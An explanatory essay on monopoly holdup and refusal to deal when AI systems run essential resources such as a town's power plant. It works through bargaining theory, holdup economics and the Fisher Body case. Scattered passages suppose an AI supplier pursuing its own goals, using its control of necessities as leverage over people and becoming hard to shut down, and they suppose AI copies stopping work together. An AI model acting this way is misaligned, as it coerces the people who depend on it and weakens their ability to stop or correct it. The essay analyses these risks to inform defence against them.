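# Monopoly holdup and refusal to deal over essential resources controlled by AI

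## What does it mean to hold people up over something they need?

A party that controls something other people cannot live without has power over them even if it never threatens to hurt anyone, because it can refuse to sell or sell only at its own price. Economists study this power as a problem of monopoly and bargaining, competition lawyers call it refusal to deal, and philosophers debate whether it can amount to coercion. AI systems are beginning to run the facilities that supply necessities, which gives whoever directs those systems control over the supply.

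Suppose a town's water pumps and hospital run on electricity from a single plant, which an AI system operates. The AI supplier is the party that sets the terms on which users get an AI-run resource. Once a year, it names a price for the next twelve months and will not negotiate, so the town must either pay or go without the power.

Automated systems can already help run energy facilities. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform for its 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan. According to People's Daily's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for the whole base. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) reports that Purdue University engineers adjusted a nuclear reactor's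 power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. A company and a university are responsible for those two sites. The town's case adds a supplier that uses its position to dictate terms.

### Necessity, monopoly and refusal

The plant's electricity is a necessity for the town. A necessity is a good whose loss would deprive people of their life, health or basic livelihood, and which has no adequate substitute in the time available. The town could perhaps build a solar farm in three years, but with only a week, it would have just the fuel in the hospital's backup tanks. So the same electricity can be a necessity this winter and an ordinary purchase later.

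Dependence of this kind can weaken control that looks secure. Suppose the town council has the legal right to shut the plant down and a key to the gate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could endanger civilisation, points out that an organisation with both legal authority and physical access can still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative to the system it would be stopping. Independent fallbacks, staff who remember how to run things by hand and rehearsed changeovers all make it easier to stop the system.

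Monopoly is separate from necessity. The plant is a monopolist because no one else within reach sells electricity. A monopoly over scented candles would give its owner some power over the price of candles but none over anyone's survival. When ten sellers compete to supply a necessity, no single seller has much power. The town faces a monopoly over a necessity. If the plant also has no other customer, because no power line runs anywhere else, the two sides are in a bilateral monopoly, in which one seller and one buyer can deal only with each other.

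A refusal to deal is a supplier's decision not to sell, or to sell only on terms that amount to not selling. Lawyers call the second kind a constructive refusal. If the AI supplier quotes a price several times the town's entire budget, it has refused to deal, even if it has formally made an offer. A supplier that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer does want the sale but won't bargain, so the town can only accept or go without. It can be hard to tell a constructive refusal from a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the difference depends on how much the town could raise if it had to.

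Under US law, any business, even a monopolist, may generally choose its business partners, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the country's competition regulators. A refusal to deal may break antitrust law if it helps a firm keep its monopoly or extend it into another market, and statutes may require companies in regulated industries to deal on non-discriminatory terms. But these are exceptions, and the antitrust ones concern harm to competition, so a price that a town finds cruel is not by itself an antitrust violation.

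### What each side has without a deal

Some figures make the town's position easier to follow. The units are arbitrary; millions of dollars will do.

- A year with the plant's power is worth 100 to the town, before it pays the supplier anything.
- A year on its old generators, which it used before the plant opened, is worth 40 after fuel and repairs.
- A year with no power is worth minus 100. The hospital closes, the water stops, and people leave or die.
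- Supplying the town for a year costs the supplier 20.

The town's payment reduces its payoff and increases the supplier's by the same amount. If they never make a deal, the supplier spends and earns nothing, so its payoff is zero.

The disagreement point is what each party is left with if they reach no agreement. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would have been if the other had never existed. People easily confuse the two because they coincide in ordinary shopping. If you and the baker cannot agree on a price, you go home with your money, just as if there had been no baker. For the town, the two can differ greatly. If the plant had never opened, the town would still be running its generators, so its baseline is 40. But if the town scrapped its generators once the plant's cheaper power arrived, failing to agree would leave it without power, and its disagreement point would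 be minus 100.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, bases an argument about advanced AI on this gap. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. If that point has dropped below the baseline, the two sides can reach a peaceful, efficient agreement that both accept, and the weaker one can still end up worse off than if they had never met. The town, for example, is better off with any deal that leaves it above minus 100 than with no deal, but many of those deals leave it below 40. Mohseni adds that disagreement is whatever follows when the parties stop cooperating, which need not be war. A party's disagreement point can worsen without violence, for instance if an AI outbids people for land, energy and materials.

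The baseline of 40 assumes that without this plant the town would have stayed on its generators, but another company might have built one instead. Falling below the baseline also does not prove that anyone did wrong. Mohseni uses it to test the hope that people and AI will both gain from dealing with each other, and does not assert that it is the right standard for judging the relationship. Under a standard of fair division, for example, a deal that leaves the town at 45 could still be unfair.

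An outside option is the best alternative a party can get by leaving the negotiation. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses the sale of a house to explain how it differs from a disagreement point. The seller can keep living in the house while haggling with a buyer, so the comfort of living there is part of the disagreement point. An offer from a second buyer is an outside option, because the seller can collect that money only by ending negotiations with the first.

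If the town's generators work and it can run them while it negotiates with the supplier, they set its disagreement point. If they are in storage, and bringing them back means signing a year's fuel contract and giving up the plant's power for that year, they are an outside option. The town then has no power while it negotiates, and gets its 40 only if it ends the talks.

| The old generators | Town's disagreement point | Town's outside option | Town's no-interaction baseline |
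|---|---|---|---|
| Working, usable during talks | 40 | None beyond the generators already running | 40 |
| In storage, usable only by giving up the plant's power for the year | −100 | 40 | 40 |
| Scrapped | −100 | None | 40 |

The difference between an outside option and a disagreement point changes what people settle for. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the prediction that an outside option affects the final deal only if the bargainer would otherwise take it. The prediction did well against the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the disagreement point.

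The table also illustrates holdup in the economic sense, which means demanding better terms after the other side has become tied to the relationship by making an investment or losing an alternative. A supplier holds the town up if it quotes a modest price while the generators work and a much higher one after the town has scrapped them, even though the baseline column stays the same.

### Who is the supplier?

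The AI supplier could be a company or a government that uses AI to run the plant, or it could be an AI system pursuing its own goals. The town might get the same electricity bill in all three cases, but whether the supplier's terms are coercive might still depend on who set them.

A company usually sells because it wants the money, which gives it a reason to keep the town alive and solvent. It also, on a common view, owes the town nothing until it signs a contract. A pair of cases in Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) shows how much can turn on that. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for $50, a reasonable and affordable price. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to hand out the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback. Both patients need the medicine, both pay $50, and neither has much choice. Yet most people would think only the second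 patient could fairly demand the money back as the product of coercion. Garnett traces the difference to what the patient already had a right to. (He goes on to argue that there is another sense of coercion, to do with how badly a life goes under someone else's power, which does not depend on rights in this way.)

So a government that runs the plant for its own citizens may be in the corrupt pharmacist's position if it owes them the power. The case of a foreign government is less clear. It may owe the town very little, but it often wants obedience, whereas a company would accept money. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion between states as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. It also warns that governments will press AI companies based in their territory into serving foreign policy.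 If that happens, the town may think it is dealing with a company when a government ministry is setting the terms.

When an AI system with its own goals refuses to supply something people need, it is unclear whether anyone is coercing them. Kiener notes in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia survey, that almost all theorists assume only a person or a group of people can coerce, and that mere circumstances cannot. A drought, for example, can leave a town with one terrible choice without coercing anyone. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the AI is only the means of coercion, and that the primary coercers are the people who decide how it is aligned, that is, what values and limits it works under. That seems right for an AI that does what its makers intended, but it is much less convincing for one whose goals nobody chose. Bargaining theory can avoid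 the question, since Mohseni's model requires only that an AI system reliably act as if it had preferences, but a charge of coercion probably requires more.

A related difficulty is that current law treats AI as mere property, with no rights, duties or direct liability, according to *Operational Agency*, a 2026 article on tracing fault in AI systems. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the bill would confirm that AI cannot count as a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. Company law may offer a way around this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's 2016 argument that an AI system could run a limited liability company without new legislation, because existing statutes allow the company's founding agreement to make an algorithm's decisions legally binding on the company. *Autonomous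 AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is more doubtful. It finds that an AI could not set up a corporation under existing rules without legal persons to oversee the corporation's management, though it might in theory create a limited liability company with no members. The town could sue a company that held it up, but if an AI system did so on its own behalf, the only defendant might be an owner who lost control of the plant some time ago.

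The motives also differ. An AI system might want the town's money, its labour, the land under the pumps, or nothing the town has. People can also withhold things from an AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats people's ability to hold back what they would otherwise produce as leverage against a far more capable AI. They have this leverage only if the AI wants what they make.

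### Withholding and force

The supplier has withheld its own electricity, and the town still has everything it owned the day before. The supplier has not committed violence by injuring people or wrecking the pumps. Nor has it stolen the generators or committed fraud, say by inventing a fuel shortage to justify the price.

An influential tradition in political philosophy holds that the state should not intervene when a supplier merely declines to sell. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Even a minimal state should act against a supplier that took the town's money in January and cut the power in March, because that supplier broke a contract. The pure case of withholding is a refusal to renew, where the supplier has honoured all of the old contract and, on this view,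 is free to decide its terms for next year.

Real cases can combine force with a refusal to deal. If the supplier sabotaged the town's generators last year and now refuses to sell, the refusal hurts the town only because of the earlier sabotage. The town would be in the same trouble if the supplier had used no force and had instead bought the generators at a fair price and melted them down.

Much of the older thinking about coercion would not treat the supplier as coercing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces a mainstream view, running from Aquinas through Hobbes and Kant into the twentieth century, that ties coercion to force, violence and threats of them. John Stuart Mill is the exception, since he thought one might as well imprison people as shut them out "from the means of earning their bread". There is reason to take Mill's view seriously even if force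 remains the central example of coercion. Anderson's dissertation, *Coercion, Agents, and Ethics*, argues that force and violence are model ways of imposing a necessity on someone because they can disrupt a person's ability to meet basic needs such as life and health. Cutting off a hospital's electricity disrupts the same needs without any force against the patients.

Now suppose the council understands the supplier's offer and votes to pay. Every member, and nearly everyone in town, prefers the deal to a year without power. The supplier told no lies and broke nothing, but the town will finish the year below 40. Can terms be coercive when everyone accepts them and no one used force? Anyone who says no has to explain why agreement given at minus 100 should count as consent. But calling the terms coercive requires explaining why the private pharmacist is not a coercer too, since she also charges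 for something her patient cannot do without.

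## How is a price set when buyer and seller have only each other?

When several pharmacies sell the same medicine, we can compare their prices to judge whether $50 is reasonable. The town has only one power plant, so it is harder to tell what a normal price for electricity would be, and harder still to tell what price would be coercive.

In a competitive market, rivals narrow the range of possible prices. If one seller asks far more than its costs, another undercuts it, and a buyer who offers too little loses out to other buyers. In a bilateral monopoly, neither side has a rival. While the town's generators still work, the supplier will not accept less than 20, its cost. The town will not pay more than 60, because at 60 it is left with 40, the same as it could get from the generators. At every price in between, the supplier wants to sell a year's power and the town wants to buy it. Supply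 equals demand at all of these prices, so that condition does not determine which one they agree on.

An experiment by Prasnikar and Roth, which Falk describes in the lecture *Bargaining experiments*, illustrates how much rivals matter. Nine people each offered a tenth person some part of $10, and the tenth could take only the best offer. Offers averaged $8.90 at first and soon approached the full $10. A town with nine plants competing to supply it could expect to pay little more than 20.

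For years, economists said little about where between 20 and 60 the price would fall, except that it would depend on "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*.

### Splitting the gain

The mathematician John Nash proposed a definite answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only one rule meets them. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list four:

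- The units used to measure each side's satisfaction make no difference.
- No other deal would be better for both sides.
- Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- If the two sides are in mirror-image positions, they do equally well.

The rule is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If the town pays a price p, it gains 60 − p compared with running its generators, and the supplier gains p − 20. The product (60 − p) × (p − 20) is largest at a price of 40, where each side gains 20. A supplier that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can do better by asking for 60, or slightly less, which a town that cares only about its own payoff will accept.

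Now suppose the town has scrapped its generators. Its disagreement point falls to −100, so its gain from a deal becomes 200 − p. The equal split now gives a price of 110, and the take-it-or-leave-it price is 200. The supplier's product and costs haven't changed, but both prices exceed the 100 that a year with power is worth to the town. The town would pay that much because a deal also spares it the loss of 100 it would now suffer without one.

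At a price of 110, each side is 90 better off than with no deal, but the town ends the year at −10, which is 50 below its no-interaction baseline of 40. The split is equal only when measured from the disagreement point. Nash's symmetry condition represents equal bargaining skill, and Binmore and colleagues warn that this kind of bargaining theory has little bearing on which agreement would be just.

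A town may not have 110, let alone 200. Suppose it can find at most 90 by raising taxes and selling buildings. The product of both sides' gains keeps rising until the price reaches 110, so Nash's rule now sets the price at 90, the most the town can pay. The supplier's take-it-or-leave-it offer would also be 90, so negotiating no longer gets the town a lower price. A supplier that wanted more would have to ask for something other than money, such as land or a say in how the town is run.

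Nash's equal split in money also assumes that an extra unit of money matters about equally across the range of possible prices. This fits the town badly, because a town down to its last funds values each remaining unit more. The town may also fear a breakdown in talks more than the supplier does, and in the model from Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), the more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share.

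### Making the other side's fallback worse

The 1950 theory assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends it to cases where threats play a role. In the 1953 model, as Binmore and colleagues present it, each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats fix the disagreement point, from which the two sides bargain.

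With money payments and an equal split, the supplier's profit is (80 + the supplier's disagreement payoff − the town's disagreement payoff) / 2, where 80 is what the two sides can produce together. With working generators, that is (80 + 0 − 40) / 2, or 20. A threat therefore raises the supplier's profit if carrying it out would hurt the town more than the supplier. A threat that would cost the supplier 10 and the town 30 raises the price from 40 to 50, and the supplier never has to carry it out if the two sides agree. The town can lower the price in the same way if, for example, it controls the plant's cooling water and can threaten to cut it off.

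The supplier could also buy up the fuel for the town's generators. If the town then had to import more expensive fuel, and a year on the generators was worth only 10, the equal-split price would rise from 40 to 55. If the supplier bought all the fuel and the town could find no substitute, the price would rise to 110. The supplier could therefore spend up to 15 on the first plan and up to 70 on the second without losing money. In both cases it would pay the fuel merchants their asking price and damage none of the town's property.

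Buying the fuel in advance also works without the other side having to believe a threat. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves. The town can dismiss a "final offer" as bluster if the supplier would rather reopen talks than lose the sale. A supplier whose prices come from software that nobody can override might be easier to believe. Repeated dealing may also help, and the town and its supplier meet every year. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's result a firmer basis and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

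### The cost of waiting

Nash's rule gives an outcome without describing how the two sides bargain. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which they take turns making offers for as long as they like. Neither can make a binding ultimatum, but delay shrinks the value of any deal. Let d₁ be the fraction of a deal's value to the supplier that remains after one round of delay, and d₂ the same fraction for the town.

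When the supplier makes an offer, it needs to leave the town only what the town could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. The town reasons the same way on its turn. If x is the supplier's share when the supplier proposes, and y is the town's share when the town proposes, then 1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

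Suppose the supplier is patient and loses 1% of a deal's value per round (d₁ = 0.99), while the town urgently needs power and loses 10% (d₂ = 0.9). The supplier's share is 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, if it makes the first offer, and still about 91% if the town does. If the town were as patient as the supplier, whoever made the first offer would get barely more than half.

Without generators, the two sides have 180 to divide, so a supplier that gets 92% of it charges about 185. This is close to the take-it-or-leave-it price of 200, even though the supplier remains willing to negotiate throughout.

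Each side can also lose a fixed amount per day of delay, whatever the deal is worth. Binmore and colleagues report that in this version, if the side that proposes first has the smaller daily loss, it takes the entire surplus, even if the difference is slight. A blackout probably resembles this case more closely. Each day without power, people in the town die and food spoils, while the plant's owner may lose little by leaving it idle.

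Real bargainers are less ruthless than these formulas predict. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) concludes that people hardly ever behave as the step-by-step reasoning behind such models predicts. In one study, participants made their early offers before looking up how much money would be left in later rounds. In another, where theory predicted that one side would get only a tenth of the initial sum, no pair agreed on that split. The 92% is therefore a poor forecast for two people haggling. It might be a better one for an AI supplier that reasons several rounds ahead, at least if the town does too.

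### Alternatives that require leaving the talks

Generators in storage give the town an outside option worth 40. Under the outside-option principle, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested in *An Outside Option Experiment*, the generators improve the town's deal only if 40 is more than the town would get by bargaining with the supplier without them. In that case, the supplier offers just enough to match the 40.

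Without any outside option, an equal split would set the price at 110 and leave the town at −10. The stored generators are worth 40, so the town can credibly threaten to leave, and the supplier has to cut its price to 60. The supplier need not go any lower, because at that price the town gets 40, the same as it would get from the generators. If the town's only alternative were a few rented generators that would leave it at −50, it would be better off accepting −10, so a threat to use them would not be credible and the price would stay at 110.

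| The town's position | Equal split | Patient supplier, urgent town | Take-it-or-leave-it offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators running during talks | 40 | 57 | 60 |
| Generators in storage | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Generators scrapped | 110 | 185 | 200 |
| Generators scrapped, town can raise only 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The middle column uses the same patience figures in every row, although a town that still had power would be in less of a hurry. Even so, stored generators save the town 125 in that column. They protect it from the worst prices but don't give it any share of the value the plant adds.

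The principle depends on who can walk out and when. In the standard model, a bargainer can leave only after refusing the other side's offer. Sloof's *Opting Out* (2005) tested what happens when the side making an offer can also leave as soon as the other refuses. Theory predicts that this gives the first proposer much more power, and the experiment supported this prediction once Sloof accounted for the many participants who disliked unequal outcomes. Binmore and colleagues also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

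### Would people refuse an unfair offer?

These prices rest on the assumption that the town accepts any deal better than its alternative. If people would rather go without than be exploited, a supplier that knows this has to offer better terms.

Economists test this with the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in a 1982 paper. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The second player accepts or refuses, and if they refuse, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about money should take any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing.

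The players in 1982 divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports that first-time proposers offered 37% on average, and that 7 of the 21 offered half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of 21 offers. Over both rounds, they refused just under a fifth. Later experiments show the same general pattern. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, and that acceptance quickly approaches zero once offers fall below 20%.

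People might turn down a mark or two out of pride but accept a month's wages. Early experiments with higher stakes did not support this, but a later one did. Falk describes games that Cameron ran in Indonesia for up to $100, when annual output per person was about $670. Refusals did not depend on the amount at stake. In American games played for $100, some responders turned down as much as $30. But few proposers make very low offers when the stakes are high, so these games gave responders few such offers to refuse. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) used much larger sums and a design that produced many low offers. It found that people refused the same percentage less often as the sum grew, with almost no refusals at the highest stakes.

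Two other findings suggest that an AI supplier might meet less resistance than a player in a laboratory. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) note in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that people more readily accept a 9-to-1 split if it results from chance or if the rules forced the proposer to make it. A town might resent a harsh price less if it seems to come from a formula. People also accept more inequality when the proposer seems to have earned the stronger position. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles, equal splits nearly vanished and responders got about a third. A supplier that built the plant could also claim to have earned its position.

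Even in the games with the highest stakes, responders who refused went home no poorer than they came, whereas a town that refused would lose its hospital and water. Responders in the laboratory also lose less by refusing a lower offer, since someone offered 5% gives up only 5%. The town would lose a lot by refusing even the highest price it could pay. If the supplier charged 90, which is all the town can raise, the town would still be 110 worse off refusing than paying. Some towns might refuse anyway, and the council members who vote to do so may not be the patients who depend on the power. But a supplier would be taking only a modest risk in betting that this town will pay.

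The supplier also has to lose something when the town refuses. Bolton and Zwick ran a version of the game in which proposers kept their share even if the responder refused. According to Falk, every offer in the last five rounds was the one that pure selfishness predicts. If the town turns down a price of 90, the supplier loses a profit of 70, which would matter to a company but not to a supplier with no use for the money.

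## How does dependence on one supplier expose the buyer to holdup?

Under an equal split, the town pays 40 for a year's power while its generators work and 110 after it has scrapped them. A sensible town might still scrap them, because the changes that make a supplier's product more useful to a buyer often make it harder for the buyer to go back. Once the buyer has made those changes, the supplier can raise its price.

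### What a supplier can capture

Holdup puts the quasi-rent at risk, which is the part of an investment's return that the investor would lose by using the investment outside the relationship. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the owner could earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 a day is the quasi-rent.

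Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer less. If a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first cannot push the price below that, so the owner risks losing only $2,000 instead of the full $3,000 at risk without a second publisher. The owner was only breaking even at $5,500, so any cut would take money needed to recover the cost of the press.

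The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait a week for another printer, so a threat to withdraw the press can work even if carrying it out would be illegal. Klein and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, since books can be printed later and anywhere in the country. The town is in the same position as the newspaper, but its hospital can tolerate even less delay.

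A supplier can become a monopolist after winning a contract against competitors. Ten companies might bid to build the town's plant. Once the town has picked one, laid cables to it and trained its staff on that company's systems, the other nine can no longer compete on equal terms. The economist Oliver Williamson named this change the "fundamental transformation". Williamson's student overview, *Transaction cost economics* (2009), describes how large investments specific to one relationship turn a contest among many bidders into dealings between a few by the time the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson's Nobel lecture, also called *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), adds that some of this dependence develops during the contract, as people learn on the job. Competitive bidding therefore protects the town only during the first contract, and only on the points it covers.

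### Gaps in the contract

Even a long-term contract leaves things out. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a contract fixing the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant would have to pay a lot to bring coal from anywhere else.

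Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what happens in some situation that could arise. Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete, because people cannot think of everything. This often does no harm, since most people do what they said they would and some do more. The danger is that when the stakes rise, as they could for the town in the coldest week of the winter, one side will keep to the letter of the agreement and abandon its spirit.

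Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory on the idea that an asset's owner decides whatever the contract does not cover. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run, which the contract does not cover. Whoever owns the press has the right to agree or refuse. Grossman and Hart call such powers residual rights of control, and define ownership as holding them. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, developed the idea further, and economists now call it the property-rights theory of the firm.

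In this theory, the two sides always agree on the second print run if it is worth doing. Ownership affects how they divide the gain, because a printer who owns the press can refuse and so gets a larger share. Similarly, a supplier that owns the town's power plant has bargaining power over everything the contract left out, even if every term in the contract is fair.

### Investments that never happen

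The risk of holdup can do damage even if holdup never occurs, because a buyer who expects it will avoid becoming dependent. Suppose the town can spend 15 to convert its heating, pumps and hospital to electric equipment that only the plant can run. A year's power would then be worth 130 to the town instead of 100, but the old generators would be useless. Since conversion adds 30 and costs 15, it gives the two sides 15 more to share.

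If the town and the supplier bargain over the price p after the conversion, the town gains 230 − p from a deal, because without power it would be at −100. The supplier gains p − 20. An equal split sets the price at 125, which would leave the town with 130 − 125 − 15 = −10 at the end of the year. It would have 60 without converting, so it doesn't convert. If the two sides had fixed the price at 40 beforehand, the town would have converted and ended the year with 75.

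| | Price | Town's payoff | Supplier's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Conversion, price bargained afterwards | 125 | −10 | 105 | 95 |
| Conversion, generators still usable | 55 | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Conversion, price fixed beforehand | 40 | 75 | 20 | 95 |

In the row with usable generators, the town spends 15 and keeps half of the extra 30, so it ends up where it started. Having to share the return on its investment removes the town's reason to convert, but the fall from 60 to −10 comes entirely from losing the generators.

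The supplier would like the town to convert because conversion would raise its profit by 85. Hart points out that the supplier can solve the problem by paying the town in advance, if the contract can specify the investment. Conversion costs the town 70 in the first year, so any payment between 70 and 85 would leave both better off that year. However, contracts cannot specify every investment. A court can check whether the town bought electric boilers, but it would struggle to check how well the town trained people to use them.

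The protection also has to last. Under a five-year contract at 40, the converted town would finish 135 ahead of a town that kept its generators and paid the same price. If the price then rose to 125, its lead would shrink by 55 a year and be gone within three years.

### The Fisher Body dispute

For decades, the standard real-world example of holdup was General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. This commitment protected Fisher's investment in machinery for GM's designs, because GM could not threaten to switch suppliers once the machines were in place. But it also made GM dependent on Fisher for closed bodies.

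Demand for closed cars then grew quickly. According to a 1978 account by Benjamin Klein and colleagues, GM thought Fisher's prices were too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. By 1924 GM found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought Fisher. Klein later added that the pricing formula rewarded waste, because Fisher could add 17.6% to every wage and freight bill.

Ronald Coase checked the records for *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and found that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. The body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were all near GM plants. GM's former president, Alfred Sloan, had testified that Fisher was unwilling to invest in these plants, but Coase reads this as a disagreement over who should pay for them. Fred Fisher, one of the brothers who ran Fisher, also joined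 GM's executive committee in 1922, which would be unlikely if he was exploiting GM. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) also describes a relationship of trust.

GM and Fisher had one real argument over location. According to Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000), GM wanted a body plant beside its Buick works in Flint, while Fisher preferred to keep shipping bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away, where it had its largest factory and other customers. By then the Fisher brothers' pay also depended on GM's results, so they had little to gain by overcharging GM.

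Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that the plants of 1922–24 were built beside GM's but maintains that Fisher held GM up by making clear that it was reluctant to build there in 1922, when GM could not switch to another supplier. This is possible in principle, since a successful threat could leave every plant in the right place and affect only who paid for it. GM did pay for the plant at Tarrytown, New York, but this is weak evidence of holdup, because Coase had learned from American businesses in 1931–32 that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their own use.

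The original story is wrong about where the plants were, and the revised version is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. But the wider theory has other support. Williamson cites a review that counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics, the field that studies these problems, and found the results broadly favourable.

### Contracts, bonds and ownership

Buyers who foresee holdup can protect themselves before any court or regulator gets involved. The simplest protection is a long contract. Williamson mentions a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. Coase thought such arrangements usually worked. His favourite example was A. O. Smith, which made car frames mainly for GM in a highly automated plant, with much equipment useful only for GM's cars. The two companies worked together well for decades without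 merging.

A contract can also assign bargaining power directly. Hart describes one that lets the buyer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer whenever the two sides renegotiate and penalises the seller for making a counteroffer. Under such a contract, the converted town could offer slightly more than 20 for its power, and the supplier would accept. Hart has seen few contracts like this. One drawback is that the supplier would gain nothing from finding a cheaper way to make electricity, because the town would lower its offer.

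Contracts also take time to enforce. In the 1970s Westinghouse cancelled its commitments to supply uranium. Klein and colleagues report that nearly three years later the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. A town that lost its power would need it back long before a court ruled.

A bond works faster. The supplier deposits money with a third party and loses it if it breaks its word. To deter a supplier from raising the price from 40 to 125 for one year, the bond would have to exceed 85. Economists also call such deposits hostages. Williamson mentions a non-monetary example on Mesopotamian tablets from around 1750 BC, in which a treaty partner called down curses on himself if he broke his promise. But a bond deters only breaches that the third party can recognise. A supplier that exploits a gap in the contract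 hasn't broken it, so it keeps its deposit.

Concern for its reputation can deter a supplier from cheating its customers. If they pay a little more than its costs, it has future profits to lose. The converted town can't switch suppliers, though, so it relies on other towns to avoid one that mistreats it. Klein and colleagues show that this protection breaks down if everyone knows when the last round of dealing will be. They argue that a franchise company whose chain has finished growing is deterred from cheating all its franchisees at once partly because its brand name would lose its resale value. An AI supplier that had already connected every town, and had no plans to sell the business, would have less to lose by cheating them.

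A second supplier gives the buyer an alternative. Hart's power plant could locate midway between several mines and accept higher transport costs. The town could pay to keep its generators able to run the new equipment. That would cut the bargained price from 125 to 55, so the town could justify spending up to 70 a year to maintain machines it never uses. Klein and colleagues count such standby facilities as a real cost of holdup because they use resources even when nobody behaves badly. The second supplier must also be independent of the first. Two power plants run by the same AI system would give the town little protection if that system set the terms for both.

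The town could also buy the plant and then give its managers orders on anything the contract would have left open. If it bought the plant while its own generators still worked, and could run it as cheaply as the supplier did, the town could convert safely and end the first year with 95, before paying for the plant. The supplier would give up a profit of 20, so any payment for that year between 20 and 35 would leave both sides better off.

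Grossman and Hart emphasise that common ownership has a drawback. A manager who works for the town has less reason to come up with improvements than one who owns the plant, because they need permission to try out an idea and may see little of the gain. Common ownership makes sense when protecting the buyer's investment matters more than protecting the manager's.

Buying the plant also fails to protect the town if the plant is useless without a particular person, who could still hold out for more money. Hart notes that purchasing the coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, since the manager could demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal. GM may have had this problem with the Fisher brothers. In 1926 it paid $136 million in its own stock for Fisher shares with a market value of $92.3 million, and it would buy only if the brothers agreed to stay. Freeland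 finds no holdup before the merger but clear evidence of it afterwards, when the brothers were GM's employees and still had skills it needed.

### When an AI runs the plant

According to Freeland, Klein argued that employees can rarely make a believable threat to leave together, because a company's knowledge is usually held by a large team and so many people would have to collude. An AI system could remove this protection against holdup. If copies of a single system do the work of several hundred people, they could all stop at once, either on the orders of the company that controls them or for the system's own reasons.

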